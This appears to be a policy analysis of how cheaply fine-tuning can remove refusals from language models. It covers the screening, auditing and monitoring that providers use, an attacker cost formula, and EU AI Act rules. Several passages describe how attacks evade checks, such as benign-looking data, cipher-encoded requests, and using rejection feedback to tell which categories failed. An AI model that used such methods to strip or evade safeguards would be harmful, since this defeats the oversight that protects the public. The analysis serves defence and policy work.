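The little evidence there is suggests that a more capable model does not need more examples before it stops refusing. If it did, that would be another way for strength to raise the cost. Ten examples brought GPT-3.5 Turbo to 89% but the smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat only to 50%, and it took 50 examples to bring the Llama model to 80%. This is a weak test, because OpenAI controlled most of the training settings for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the researchers chose those for the Llama model.

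Models of the same ability have also become smaller over time. Volkov points out that the 65-billion-parameter version of the first Llama, Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-3 with 3.8 billion parameters all score about 68% on MMLU. Phi-3 has about a seventeenth as many parameters as the first Llama, so if machine time is proportional to size, the cost of altering a model of that ability fell about 17-fold, not counting any improvement in methods.

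*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that dangerous capabilities in Llama 3 models increased with size once safeguards were removed. An attacker who chooses the 70-billion-parameter version over the 8-billion one pays at most about a dollar more for machine time.

The evidence on model size comes from a few models, and one organization, Palisade Research, contributed to all three Llama studies. No study fine-tuned a whole family of models on the same data and reported the exact cost, failed runs and model ability at each size. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 are the strongest models with a reported price in these studies. Both are well behind the leading models of late 2026, and a newer model with better refusal training could need more data or more attempts.

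## Provider checks and what they add to the cost

To interrupt a fine-tuning attack, the provider of a closed model can reject the training data, test the finished model before the customer can use it, monitor the customer's prompts, or close the account. The published costs of altering OpenAI's models are for jobs that passed whatever checks were running at the time. How much the checks add to the cost depends on how many attempts they stop and how much each failed attempt costs the attacker.

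### Screening the uploaded data

Before training starts, Microsoft checks the training file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which describes this check, was written when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models its customers could fine-tune. If the file contains such content above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and asks them to fix the data and try again. It does not charge for the failed job.

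OpenAI screens uploads too. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer quotes a rejection message saying that the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or is an attempt to produce a model that would violate them. "Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates some suspicious examples. It probably has to, because a provider that rejected every file with a flagged entry would turn away many ordinary customers. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports that OpenAI's public moderation classifier flags 10.75% of the entries in HelpSteer, a harmless dataset published by Nvidia, including a reflection on death.

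Two early tests of OpenAI's screening appear to conflict, most likely because OpenAI tightened its filter between them. Zhan and colleagues' training data still passed the filter that OpenAI added in response to their study. Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) report in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* that OpenAI's filter blocked the same data.

Pelrine and colleagues also tried to fine-tune GPT-4 on two overtly harmful datasets, one of 10 examples and one of 100, but OpenAI's filter rejected both. GPT-3.5 had no such protection, and the same datasets raised its rate of harmful answers from 64% to 90% and 92%. OpenAI had therefore already blocked the simplest kind of attack on GPT-4. Qi and colleagues had carried out this kind of attack on GPT-3.5 with ten examples for less than 20 cents.

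Screening is much less effective when the data contains nothing harmful. Pelrine and colleagues trained GPT-4 on several ordinary datasets, all of which passed the filter. On test requests worded to encourage an answer, the unaltered model gave harmful answers 0.8% of the time, and the fine-tuned versions did so between 1.3% and 80.8% of the time, depending on the dataset. When the researchers asked plainly, the version with the highest rate answered only 3.5% of requests.

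Filtering the training data raises the cost of crude attacks but can't guarantee that the model will still refuse harmful requests afterwards. OpenAI has changed its checks since 2023, so results from that year don't measure the present filter. Screening still had gaps in 2025, when Egler and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI models using eight published types of attack that existing defences had missed.

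### Testing the trained model

A provider can also test the model after training, which in principle catches weakened refusals whatever caused them. OpenAI tests every fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, threats, instructions for self-harm, advice on illicit acts and sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own threshold, and if too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and withholds it if the rate of harmful output is too high. Microsoft doesn't charge for the training run in that case either, so the attacker loses time but pays no fee.

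Both companies explain which categories a model failed because honest customers need that information to correct their data. An attacker receives the same explanation.

The way a test phrases its requests can matter more than the number of requests. The GPT-4 version that answered 80.8% of one set of requests and 3.5% of another would look dangerous if the provider used the first set and nearly normal if it used the second. Egler and colleagues found the same problem with several of their eight attacks. The altered models seemed fairly safe on a standard set of 330 harmful requests, and the researchers saw the harmful behaviour only when they adapted the requests to the particular attack.

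*CANARY* (2026) proposes an alternative detection method based on a model's internal signals and checks whether harmless fine-tuning sets it off. The researchers trained one model on harmful medical advice, another to adopt a harmless legal persona, and a third on random text. The method did not distinguish the two harmless cases from no contamination, which is the desired result. In a separate test of the models' written answers, the harmful training produced harmful output on 13% to 27% of 30 prompts, and the other two produced none. Two harmless cases are too few to estimate the method's false-alarm rate among real customers, whose data is far more varied.

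### An AI auditor for each job

Egler and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to adapt the test to the attack automatically. They gave it access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one, and asked it to investigate. It could read individual examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, compare both models' answers to its questions, run code, and run an adapted version of the set of 330 requests. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider chooses the score at which to block a model.

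The researchers tested this auditor on 13 models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, eight with the attacks and five with harmless data. The auditor examined each model 20 times with each combination of tools, so each combination was used in 160 audits of attacked models and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows how many of the 160 the auditor caught at different false alarm rates.

| What the auditor used | Caught at 0% false alarms | At 1% | At 5% |
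|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, both models, adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits of data and both models, then a review | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The best-known result is the auditor's 56.2% detection rate with all tools. Every attack in the sample had already evaded the existing defences, so this rate measures what an auditor would add to them, though it would be poor for a check working alone. The auditor caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time.

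The false-alarm rate is much less certain. The 1% figure comes from one false alarm in 100 harmless audits, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 5.4%. The true uncertainty is wider because those audits cover only five models. With all tools, accepting that one false alarm raised the detection rate from 6.2% to 56.2%. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same audits they report results on, which tends to make a detector look better than it is.

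An average audit took several minutes and cost about $1, less than 1% of the $120 that Egler and colleagues paid OpenAI for an average fine-tuning job. The $1 is for an auditor that used only the data and both models, and it caught 20.3% of attacks at the 1% false-alarm rate. The version that caught 56.2% cost more, but they don't say how much. The reviewed version starts with ten separate audits, so it would cost at least $10.

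The audit would also add a larger percentage to the cost of a small job than to that of a $120 job. At $1, it would add 15% to the $6.58 fee for repeating the 2023 job on GPT-4.1, and the reviewed version of the audit would cost more than the training. An attacker needs only a small job, so a provider that audited only large jobs to save money would miss the ones that matter most here.

A better model would probably make a better auditor. With access to the data and both models, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of attacks at the 1% rate, and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 20.3%. Both auditors date from 2025. Attackers would also adapt. The researchers tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

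### Monitoring and suspension

After a model is deployed, whether fine-tuned or not, Microsoft checks prompts and answers in real time and filters harmful content. It also looks for patterns of use that suggest a customer is breaking its rules. When it detects possible abuse, it notifies the customer and warns that service may be interrupted if they don't respond. Eligible customers can apply to turn off human review, although Microsoft cautions that detection may then be less accurate.

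OpenAI's *Safety checks* sets out a sequence of sanctions for GPT-5 and later models. OpenAI sorts requests by risk, and if an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5. A business that serves many people can give each user an identifier, which lets OpenAI block one user without blocking the others. OpenAI currently has no way to unblock an identifier, even one blocked by mistake.

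OpenAI's fine-tuning price list covers only GPT-4.1 and its mini version, so the timetable of suspension after a week of warnings may not apply to fine-tuned models. OpenAI also reserves a more general right to limit access or block an account for suspicious activity. Suspension after a week penalizes sustained misuse, but the customer keeps any answers already received, which only a real-time filter could have blocked.

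*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tests a possible improvement to providers' filters for one family of attacks, in which the customer disguises harmful requests with a code. The researchers trained a small classifier on the internal activity of fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B. It was more than 99% accurate overall and 96.8% accurate on the hardest code absent from its training data. A separate language model that read the prompts was only 46% accurate in its worst case.

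The researchers describe the classifier's false-alarm rates as "low to moderate" and did not test it against attackers who knew about it and adapted. A monitor also checks every prompt instead of running once per job. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless prompts, a customer who sent a million of them would trigger 5,000 false alarms.

### The attacker's expected cost

These checks can be added to the bill with a short formula. Let *D* be the cost of the training data, *F* the fine-tuning fee, *p* the chance that one attempt passes every check, and *K* the cost of losing an account. An attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, of which (1 − *p*)/*p* fail:

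expected cost = *D* + *F*/*p* + *K*(1 − *p*)/*p*

Take the $180 dataset from 2023, the $6.58 fee for GPT-4.1, and a one-in-ten chance of passing:

$180 + $6.58/0.1 + *K* × 0.9/0.1 ≈ $246 + 9*K*

This version assumes that the attacker can submit the same data again. If the attacker has to make a new dataset after every failure, they also pay for data ten times on average, and the expected cost is ($180 + $6.58)/0.1 + 9*K*, or about $1,866 + 9*K*.

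The table gives both versions for other values of *p*. It also gives a third version, in which the attacker remakes the data each time but uses public prompts and automatic sorting, at 11 cents a dataset. The 44% row corresponds to an auditor that would catch 56.2% of attempts.

| Chance of passing | $180 dataset, reused | $180 dataset, remade | 11-cent dataset, remade | Plus lost accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
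| 90% | $187 | $207 | $7 | 0.1*K* |
| 44% | $195 | $426 | $15 | 1.3*K* |
| 10% | $246 | $1,866 | $67 | 9*K* |
| 1% | $838 | $18,658 | $669 | 99*K* |

Fees and the cost of automated data provide almost no deterrence. Checks that stopped nine attempts in ten would raise that cost from about $7 to $67, and checks that stopped 99 in 100 would still leave it below $700. The expensive column assumes that people write and label every new dataset, which an attacker no longer has to pay for. Most of the deterrence has to come from *K*, the value of the account lost when an attempt fails. At a 10% chance of passing, lost accounts cost more than the automated data and fees together once an account is worth more than about $7.50.

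Microsoft charges the customer only for the attempt that passes, so the middle term becomes *F* instead of *F*/*p*. If Microsoft's fee were also $6.58, the cost in the first example would fall from $246 to $187, and the $59 saved over nine failures would be too little to affect anybody's decision.

*K* is hard to estimate. Losing access could ruin a business whose product depends on the provider's models, but someone who opened an account only to attempt an attack would lose whatever it took to open it and perhaps some prepaid credit. The formula also assumes that every failure leads to suspension, but Microsoft invites customers to try again in its message about rejected data. If only one failure in ten led to suspension, the last term in the example would fall from 9*K* to 0.9*K*.

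OpenAI has probably raised *K* more by closing its fine-tuning service to newcomers than by any of its checks. Since May 2026, newcomers have not been able to start fine-tuning jobs, so an attacker who loses an eligible account can't replace it by signing up again. If no other account is available, the attacker gets only one attempt, and the formula no longer applies. With a 10% chance of passing, the attack has a 90% chance of failing, however much money the attacker has.

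The value of *p* is no easier to establish, because it combines every check. Three independent checks that each stopped 54% of attempts would together let through about 10%. But real checks overlap. A screen for harmful data and an auditor that relies on reading the same data will tend to miss the same attacks, so *p* is higher than the product of their separate pass rates. Repeated attempts aren't independent either, since a provider that has rejected one job can look more closely at the next one from the same customer.

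The formula omits labour, which may deter people more than the costs it includes. Building a new dataset after a rejection takes time, and finding out why the old one failed takes skill that most people lack. If each of ten attempts took an hour of work worth $100, labour would add $1,000.

The largest cost missing from this estimate may be the risk of being identified. A customer who pays for fine-tuning usually leaves a payment record, and a rejected file of harmful examples is evidence of what they were trying to do. Suppose, for illustration, that each failed attempt carried a 1% chance of being identified and suffering a loss worth $50,000. Nine failures would add $4,500 to the expected cost, far more than the data and the fees. Even a small chance of a serious consequence can therefore outweigh the prices in the table. The risk depends on what records the provider keeps. Microsoft,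 for instance, stores only the final verdict from its safety evaluation, not the training data it examined.

### What the checks cost honest customers

The same checks apply to people with ordinary data, and some of them lose time and money. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a dataset that OpenAI's public moderation classifier did not flag, even at a very strict setting. OpenAI rejected the same dataset for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their smaller versions. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reports repeating an earlier job with identical data and settings, but the new model failed the OpenAI safety test that the first had passed. According to a reply in the thread, OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

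A customer reports in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* (2026) that three jobs finished training and then failed because OpenAI's safety test stopped with an internal error. Other customers had reported the same fault with harmless data that February. These are individual forum complaints, and nobody has confirmed that the data was as clean as the customers believed. Wrongful failures probably happen, but the complaints don't show how often.

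A worked example gives a better idea of the scale. Suppose customers submit 10,000 jobs, 10 of them malicious, and the provider uses an auditor with a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate:

malicious jobs caught = 10 × 0.562 ≈ 6

honest jobs flagged = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

About 95% of the flagged jobs are honest. Honest jobs are so much more common that even an auditor that caught every malicious job would still flag ten honest ones for each malicious one. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.06%, or one honest job in 1,800. Testing whether an auditor had reached that rate would take thousands of harmless models, and Egler and colleagues had five. Their 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain enough that the number of honest jobs flagged could be from about 18 to 540.

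False alarms limit how far a provider can raise *K*. If it closed an account after every alarm, it would expel about 100 honest customers to remove six attackers. An honest business usually has more to lose than an attacker with a new account. Not charging for failed jobs is easier to justify, and at $120 a job it would save the 100 honest customers about $12,000.

False alarms also affect some customers more than others. The auditor gave high risk scores to a model trained on data about proteins and disease because it misclassified the data as false medical information. Another model, trained on text in Kashmiri, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent or helpful. Customers who work in medicine, computer security or less common languages could therefore fail the audit repeatedly, while most others never trigger an alarm.

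A person could review each flagged job before the provider acted. If each review took an hour and cost $100, reviewing about 100 flagged jobs would cost $10,000, as much as 10,000 of the $1 audits. Spread over all customers, the combined cost of audits and reviews would be about $2 per job.

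## What low cost implies for policy on fine-tuning access

Auditing every fine-tuning job and having a person review the flagged ones would cost about $2 a job, which any provider could afford. Whether providers should also limit who can fine-tune, or which models they can fine-tune, depends on more than the price of an attack. Restriction is justified only if four claims are true: the price deters almost nobody, the altered model keeps its ability, that ability adds to what a malicious user could get elsewhere, and the provider's checks don't restore the barrier to misuse.

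A rough formula shows how the claims combine:

harm from fine-tuning access = *N* × *w* × *s* × (*A* − *B*)

Here *N* is the number of people who want to misuse a model, *w* is the share of them who would accept the cost and risk of altering one, and *s* is the share of that group who get past the checks. *A* is the harm each could do with the altered model, and *B* is the harm each could do without it. If any factor is close to zero, a restriction prevents little harm, however cheap the attack is.

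### The case for restriction

The evidence is strongest on price. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on automatically prepared data costs $6.69, which would deter few people with a serious harmful purpose.

But money may never have been the main barrier for most people. An attacker also needs some technical skill, time to recover from failed attempts and a willingness to leave payment records with the provider. One skilled person can alter an open-weight model and share it with everyone, but a customer who shares access to an altered closed model risks their account. So for closed models, *w* could be small even though the fee is trivial. The cost studies don't measure how many people would go through with an attack.

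The evidence that altered models keep their ability is also fairly good, since GPT-4 lost at most three points on any test in the 2023 study. The strongest counterargument is that removing refusals can only release knowledge the model already has. Stanford HAI lists filtering harmful material out of the original model's training data as one protection. An attacker who removed such a model's refusals would get less harmful knowledge from it, and would have to supply the rest in the fine-tuning data.

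Filtering training data probably works better for narrow, specialized knowledge than for general skills. A model that can find faults in software helps both the people who repair them and those who exploit them, and a developer can't filter out one use and keep the other. Filtering also has to happen before the most expensive stage of training, so it can't protect models that are already on sale.

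How much the altered model adds depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, describes systems up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. According to Computer Weekly, the institute also found that models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from under 10% two years earlier. If a malicious user could use these abilities for any purpose, *A* might be large.

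Those results come from advanced models, though, and customers can mostly fine-tune only weaker ones. As of late 2026, OpenAI offers fine-tuning on nothing newer than GPT-4.1. Also, a model's good advice in a test does not show that it could enable a novice to finish a dangerous project. The claim is therefore weak for the models OpenAI still lets customers fine-tune, but it would be much stronger if a provider opened its best model to fine-tuning.

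An attacker may not need to fine-tune anything. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals without changing the model, and it involves no training fee. What protects a given level of ability is the cheapest of the available routes:

barrier = min(cost of a jailbreak, cost of a fine-tuning attack, cost of altering a comparable open-weight model)

When a jailbreak took minutes, closing a fine-tuning API would have made a model's safeguards hardly any harder to bypass. Jailbreaks have since become harder for some models. Computer Weekly reports that the time testers at the AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours over multiple model generations. The institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, though only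 for certain kinds of request.

At $100 an hour, six hours of expert work cost $600, about 90 times the $6.69 for altering GPT-4.1. The comparison is a little unfair because the $6.69 excludes the attacker's labor, but it still suggests that fine-tuning matters more as other safeguards improve. A provider that spends heavily on resisting jailbreaks and then sells cheap fine-tuning of the same model may only have shifted the weak point to fine-tuning.

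The remaining defense is the provider's checks. The best configuration that Egler and colleagues tested caught 56.2% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, and Stanford HAI concluded in 2024 that no existing protection was foolproof. But imperfect checks can still deter attackers who can't risk being caught even once.

The claim that checks on fine-tuning fail is probably true where an attacker can cheaply open another account after each failed attempt, but it is much weaker where a lost account is hard to replace.

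These points support restricting fine-tuning of a provider's strongest models while accounts are easy to replace. They give much less support to restricting models that open-weight models already match.

### How close fine-tuning brings closed models to open ones

Stanford HAI published its brief on January 8, 2024, when American policymakers were considering export controls and other limits on releasing open models. The brief describes closed models with fine-tuning APIs as "much closer to open-access models in risk profile". Based on tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, it describes closed and open models as equally easy and affordable to alter.

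OpenAI had argued that models such as GPT-3.5 are not high-risk if the provider bans high-risk uses, checks for misuse and takes reasonable precautions. A customer's ability to remove those precautions by fine-tuning undermines that argument.

The finding that fine-tuning APIs are as risky as open releases doesn't settle whether governments should tighten the rules for APIs or relax them for open releases. Stanford HAI concluded that policymakers should stop relying on the distinction between open and closed models and concentrate on how people use the models, on sharing information and on reducing risk.

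The brief compares the two kinds of model when someone removes their refusals, but they differ more in what happens next. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides protections into three groups. System safeguards stop someone with access from getting harmful behavior out of the system, access safeguards keep that person out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. Fine-tuning removes only the trained refusals, which are part of the first group, so a host keeps an advantage in all three.

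Much of the advantage of hosting a model over releasing it for download comes from logs. When a host learns of a new kind of attack, it can search its logs for customers who have already used it, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do. The host can also withdraw a model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but reserves the right to move faster if safety requires it.

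These powers reduce risk only if the host uses them, and in 2023 OpenAI used few of them on GPT-3.5. Stanford HAI's description of open and closed models as evenly matched was reasonable for that model at the time. The researchers expected that closed models might eventually be easier to protect, though inspecting all customers' data would reduce privacy. OpenAI now screens the training data and tests every fine-tuned model, so the gap between open and closed models has probably widened since the brief came out.

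The host of a closed model can suspend a customer's account but can't take back answers the customer already has. Suspension is therefore much more useful against misuse that needs weeks of help, such as running a long fraud, than against misuse that needs a single piece of information. A closed model with fine-tuning access and no real-time filter is almost as exposed to the second kind of misuse as an open model.

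### What closing an API would change

Closing a fine-tuning API only removes the models that customers could fine-tune through it. The relevant gap is therefore between the best closed model that customers can fine-tune and the best open-weight model, not between the best closed and open models overall, which people often compare.

OpenAI's wind-down of fine-tuning probably takes little away from a determined attacker in late 2026. Anyone can fine-tune Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer open-weight model, through Thinking Machines at a similar price, about $8 a job, and GPT-4.1 is unlikely to still be the stronger model. Closing fine-tuning for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash could matter more because that model is newer than GPT-4.1.

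The calculation would change if a provider offered fine-tuning on its leading model. Suppose open-weight models of equal ability appear *L* months after a closed model's release, and the provider waits *d* months before opening that model to fine-tuning. The period in which the API gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere is:

exposure = *L* − *d* months, or zero if *d* is larger than *L*

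If open-weight models lagged a commercial model by nine months, opening fine-tuning at launch would create nine months of exposure, and waiting six months would reduce that to three. Waiting the full nine would give attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get, and honest customers would still get access, only later. A provider that tied the waiting period to the lag would shorten it as open-weight models caught up and lengthen it if they fell behind.

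The lag of open-weight models would have to be measured on the abilities that matter, such as laboratory work and computer intrusion. A model that trails by months on general tests can trail by much more or much less on these. Some companies also announce results for open-weight models on tests where those models do unusually well, which would make the lag look too short.

Closing a fine-tuning API can also push honest customers towards open-weight models. Some of these customers would accidentally weaken a model's refusals while fine-tuning it, then run it without a host's filters. A restriction that prevented few attacks could therefore increase the number of poorly protected models in use.

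### Whom each restriction burdens

A provider or a government can make attacks more expensive in several ways besides closing the API. These measures raise different parts of the attacker's cost, and different people pay for them.

| Option | What it raises for an attacker | Who else bears a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ending access | Removes that provider's models as a route | Everyone who fine-tunes |
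| Vetting customers | Value of an account, risk of identification | Newcomers, individuals, small firms |
| Deposits | Price of each failed attempt | Customers short of cash or wrongly flagged |
| Waiting periods | Time needed to replace an account | New customers |
| Audit of each job | Number of attempts | Customers with unusual data |
| Monitoring tuned models | Risk of suspension after training | All customers, through loss of privacy |
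| Liability for modifiers | Expected penalty | Firms that weaken refusals by accident |
| Higher token price | Training fee | Customers with large datasets |

Raising the token price is the weakest option in the table for deterring a cheap attack. The smallest dataset in the 2023 study had about 34 pairs, or 26,300 billable tokens over three epochs. To make that job cost $1,000, a provider would have to charge about $38,000 per million tokens, 1,520 times what OpenAI charges for GPT-4.1. At that rate, a legitimate job that now costs $120 would cost about $182,000.

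Changing the price per token would not deter attackers, because they need fewer tokens than most honest customers do. A flat fee per job would at least charge everyone the same amount, but it would fall hardest on students and small businesses with small jobs, whose bills are the most similar to an attacker's.

A deposit targets attackers better because honest customers usually get it back. Suppose a provider takes a $1,000 deposit for each job and keeps it if an auditor that detects 56.2% of attacks flags the job. An attacker who keeps trying fails about 1.28 times before succeeding, and so loses $1,283 on average. An honest customer with a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged loses an average of $10 per job.

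Even so, most of the confiscated money would come from honest customers, because they far outnumber attackers. In the earlier example of 10,000 jobs, 10 of them malicious, the provider would keep about $100,000 from honest customers and $6,000 from attackers. Having a person review each alarm before the provider keeps a deposit would correct most of this. The provider could also hold the deposit for some months after training and keep it if the customer misuses the finished model.

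A waiting period can also delay attackers more than honest customers. If new accounts had to wait 30 days before fine-tuning, and one attempt in ten passed the checks, an attacker who lost an account with each failure would need about 300 days on average to succeed, while an honest customer would wait only once. But an attacker who opened ten accounts on the same day could make all ten attempts after 30 days, so the delay does little unless the provider can tell that the accounts belong to one person.

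Vetting is therefore the most important of these options, because it determines how easily an attacker can replace an account, and so how much deposits, delays and audits achieve. A provider could ask for proof of identity, a registered business or a record of ordinary use. OpenAI already seems to vary access to its cyber models by customer. In its retirement notice for one of them, it tells customers to move to the most capable cyber model "available to you".

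Vetting favors large, established organizations. An independent researcher, or a developer in a country where identity documents are hard to verify remotely, may fail it for reasons unrelated to risk. Vetting also has to operate across the industry to be fully effective, because a customer suspended by one provider can apply to another. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, between 70% and 91% of respondents, depending on the kind of risk, agreed that sharing information about incidents and security threats would reduce serious risks. The survey did not ask about fine-tuning, but if providers warned each other about customers they had suspended, those customers would find it harder to get an account elsewhere.

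Auditing a fine-tuned model before release and monitoring it afterward complement each other. An audit can miss an attack whose harmful behavior appears only under special conditions. Monitoring can catch that behavior when the customer triggers it, but the provider has to inspect ordinary customers' prompts for as long as the model runs. Hospitals and law firms, which often have good reasons to fine-tune, may be the least able to accept this inspection.

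Holding people liable for the models they modify would mostly affect those who can be found and can pay. It would do little to deter anonymous attackers, but it would strongly encourage businesses to test their own fine-tuned models. Stanford HAI give the example of a school app whose developer doesn't realize that customizing the model removed its protections. They recommend that providers warn customers of this, and they want companies to share their safety training methods so that customers can restore the refusals after fine-tuning.

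Holding a customer liable for a loss of protection would be hard to justify if the provider never mentioned it and gave the customer no means of repairing it. Liability becomes fairer when the provider supplies a warning and the tools for repair. It also covers open-weight models, which none of the account-based options do.

Honest users would lose most from a complete ban on fine-tuning. Some could instead put longer instructions in each prompt, which newer models follow better, but these users would pay for the instructions every time. Others need fine-tuning because their task is hard to describe but easy to demonstrate, or because a small fine-tuned model is much cheaper to run than a large one that hasn't been fine-tuned. Safety researchers would also lose the access that let them discover and report these attacks. Stanford HAI recommends legal protection for such research and guidance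 on which results are safe to publish.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to document the models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

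Somebody who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one and take on these duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens in principle if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

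Modifiers who don't know the original figure and can't estimate it instead use a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

The guidelines include a formula for estimating the computation used to train many language models, in which *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens:

operations ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

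The 2023 job had 263,229 billable tokens. On a 70-billion-parameter model it would take:

6 × 70,000,000,000 × 263,229 ≈ 1.1 × 10^17 operations

The lower of the two substitute thresholds, about 3.3 × 10^22 floating-point operations, is 300,000 times the compute used in the 2023 job, and the other is 30 million times that compute. To reach even the lower threshold, a customer would have to train the model on about 79 billion tokens. At Google Cloud's price for Llama 3.3 70B, that would cost about $533,000, compared with $1.77 for the 2023 job.

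The main test gives a similar result without any assumption about the model's size. Fine-tuning on *d* tokens takes about 6 × *P* × *d* operations, so *P* appears on both sides and cancels out:

6 × *P* × *d* > ⅓ × 6 × *P* × *D*, which means *d* > *D* / 3

A modifier therefore reaches the threshold only by training on at least a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission's examples include language models trained on 3.3 trillion to 36 trillion tokens. For the 3.3 trillion token model, a third is 1.1 trillion tokens, about four million times the size of the 2023 job.

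Counting more of the attacker's work wouldn't change this. For models with systemic risk, the European Commission counts the computation used to generate training data that isn't public, even for examples the developer discarded. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one. If a 70-billion-parameter model wrote all 539 answers from the 2023 study, the total would rise by about 18%, to 1.3 × 10^17 operations.

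A lower compute threshold would fail for the same reason as a higher token price. A threshold low enough to include the 2023 job would also include almost every honest fine-tuning job, because most are at least as large. Computation is a reasonable guide to how much new ability someone has added to a model, but removing refusals adds hardly any, so the amount of computation is almost useless for detecting whether someone has removed them.

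The European Commission did not design its computation threshold to cover low-cost fine-tuning that removes safeguards. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that the Commission wants most developers to be able to build on existing models without heavy regulation. In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, which is meant mainly for a future in which modifiers use more computation.

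A different reading is possible because the threshold is only an indicator. The underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, which removing the safeguards of a very capable model could plausibly cause. The guidelines also don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a modifier far below the threshold has little reason to expect a case.

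The duties would also miss many attackers, because a provider is someone who places a model on the market, and a person who alters a model for private use doesn't do that. The duties would matter more for people who publish altered open-weight models, but nearly all of them will also be below the threshold.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it isn't obvious who counts as the modifier. The customer chooses the data, while the host runs the training and keeps the resulting model. The Commission says this needs case-by-case assessment. It also says control over the model's weights may be an important factor, which suggests that the host is the modifier.

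If the host also developed the model, its duties probably still apply to the altered version. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that later development by the original provider, including fine-tuning, counts as part of the same model's life and never creates a new model. On this reading, OpenAI or Google would have to consider fine-tuned versions when assessing the risks of the original. A company such as Thinking Machines, which trains other developers' open-weight models, would be harder to hold responsible, because it is not the original provider and a typical job falls far below the threshold.

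The guidelines also limit what the developers of open-weight models can do through their licences. Free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone modify it without restriction, so a clause against removing the safeguards would seem to forfeit the exemption. A developer may verify users before they download the model, provided this doesn't discriminate unfairly. But the licence must let those users pass the model on, so verification can slow its spread only at the original download.

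### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, covers only models with systemic risk, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. The chapter is more relevant to fine-tuning than the compute threshold is, because it covers risk over a model's whole life.

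Companies that sign the code agree to re-examine a model at points they define in advance. These points can depend on time, computation, or changes in who has access to the model or what they can do with it. Opening a model to fine-tuning changes both access and use, so a company would find it hard to justify not evaluating the model again.

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the code's examples of safety measures include training a model to refuse harmful requests and introducing access in phases. A company could start with registered API users and widen access if monitoring goes well. Fine-tuning isn't in that example, but the same approach would suit it.

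The EU's AI Office, which enforces these duties, gave more detail in July 2026 at a meeting with the companies that had signed. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the monitoring companies must do after release can include analysing how people use a model. This is a reason for a host with fine-tuning customers to keep monitoring altered models rather than only test them once.

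The AI Office also said that companies may rely on the code's provisions on marginal risk only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists, or *A* − *B* in the formula above. A provider that defends fine-tuning access by pointing to equally capable open-weight models may therefore struggle to persuade the office, even when the argument is sound.

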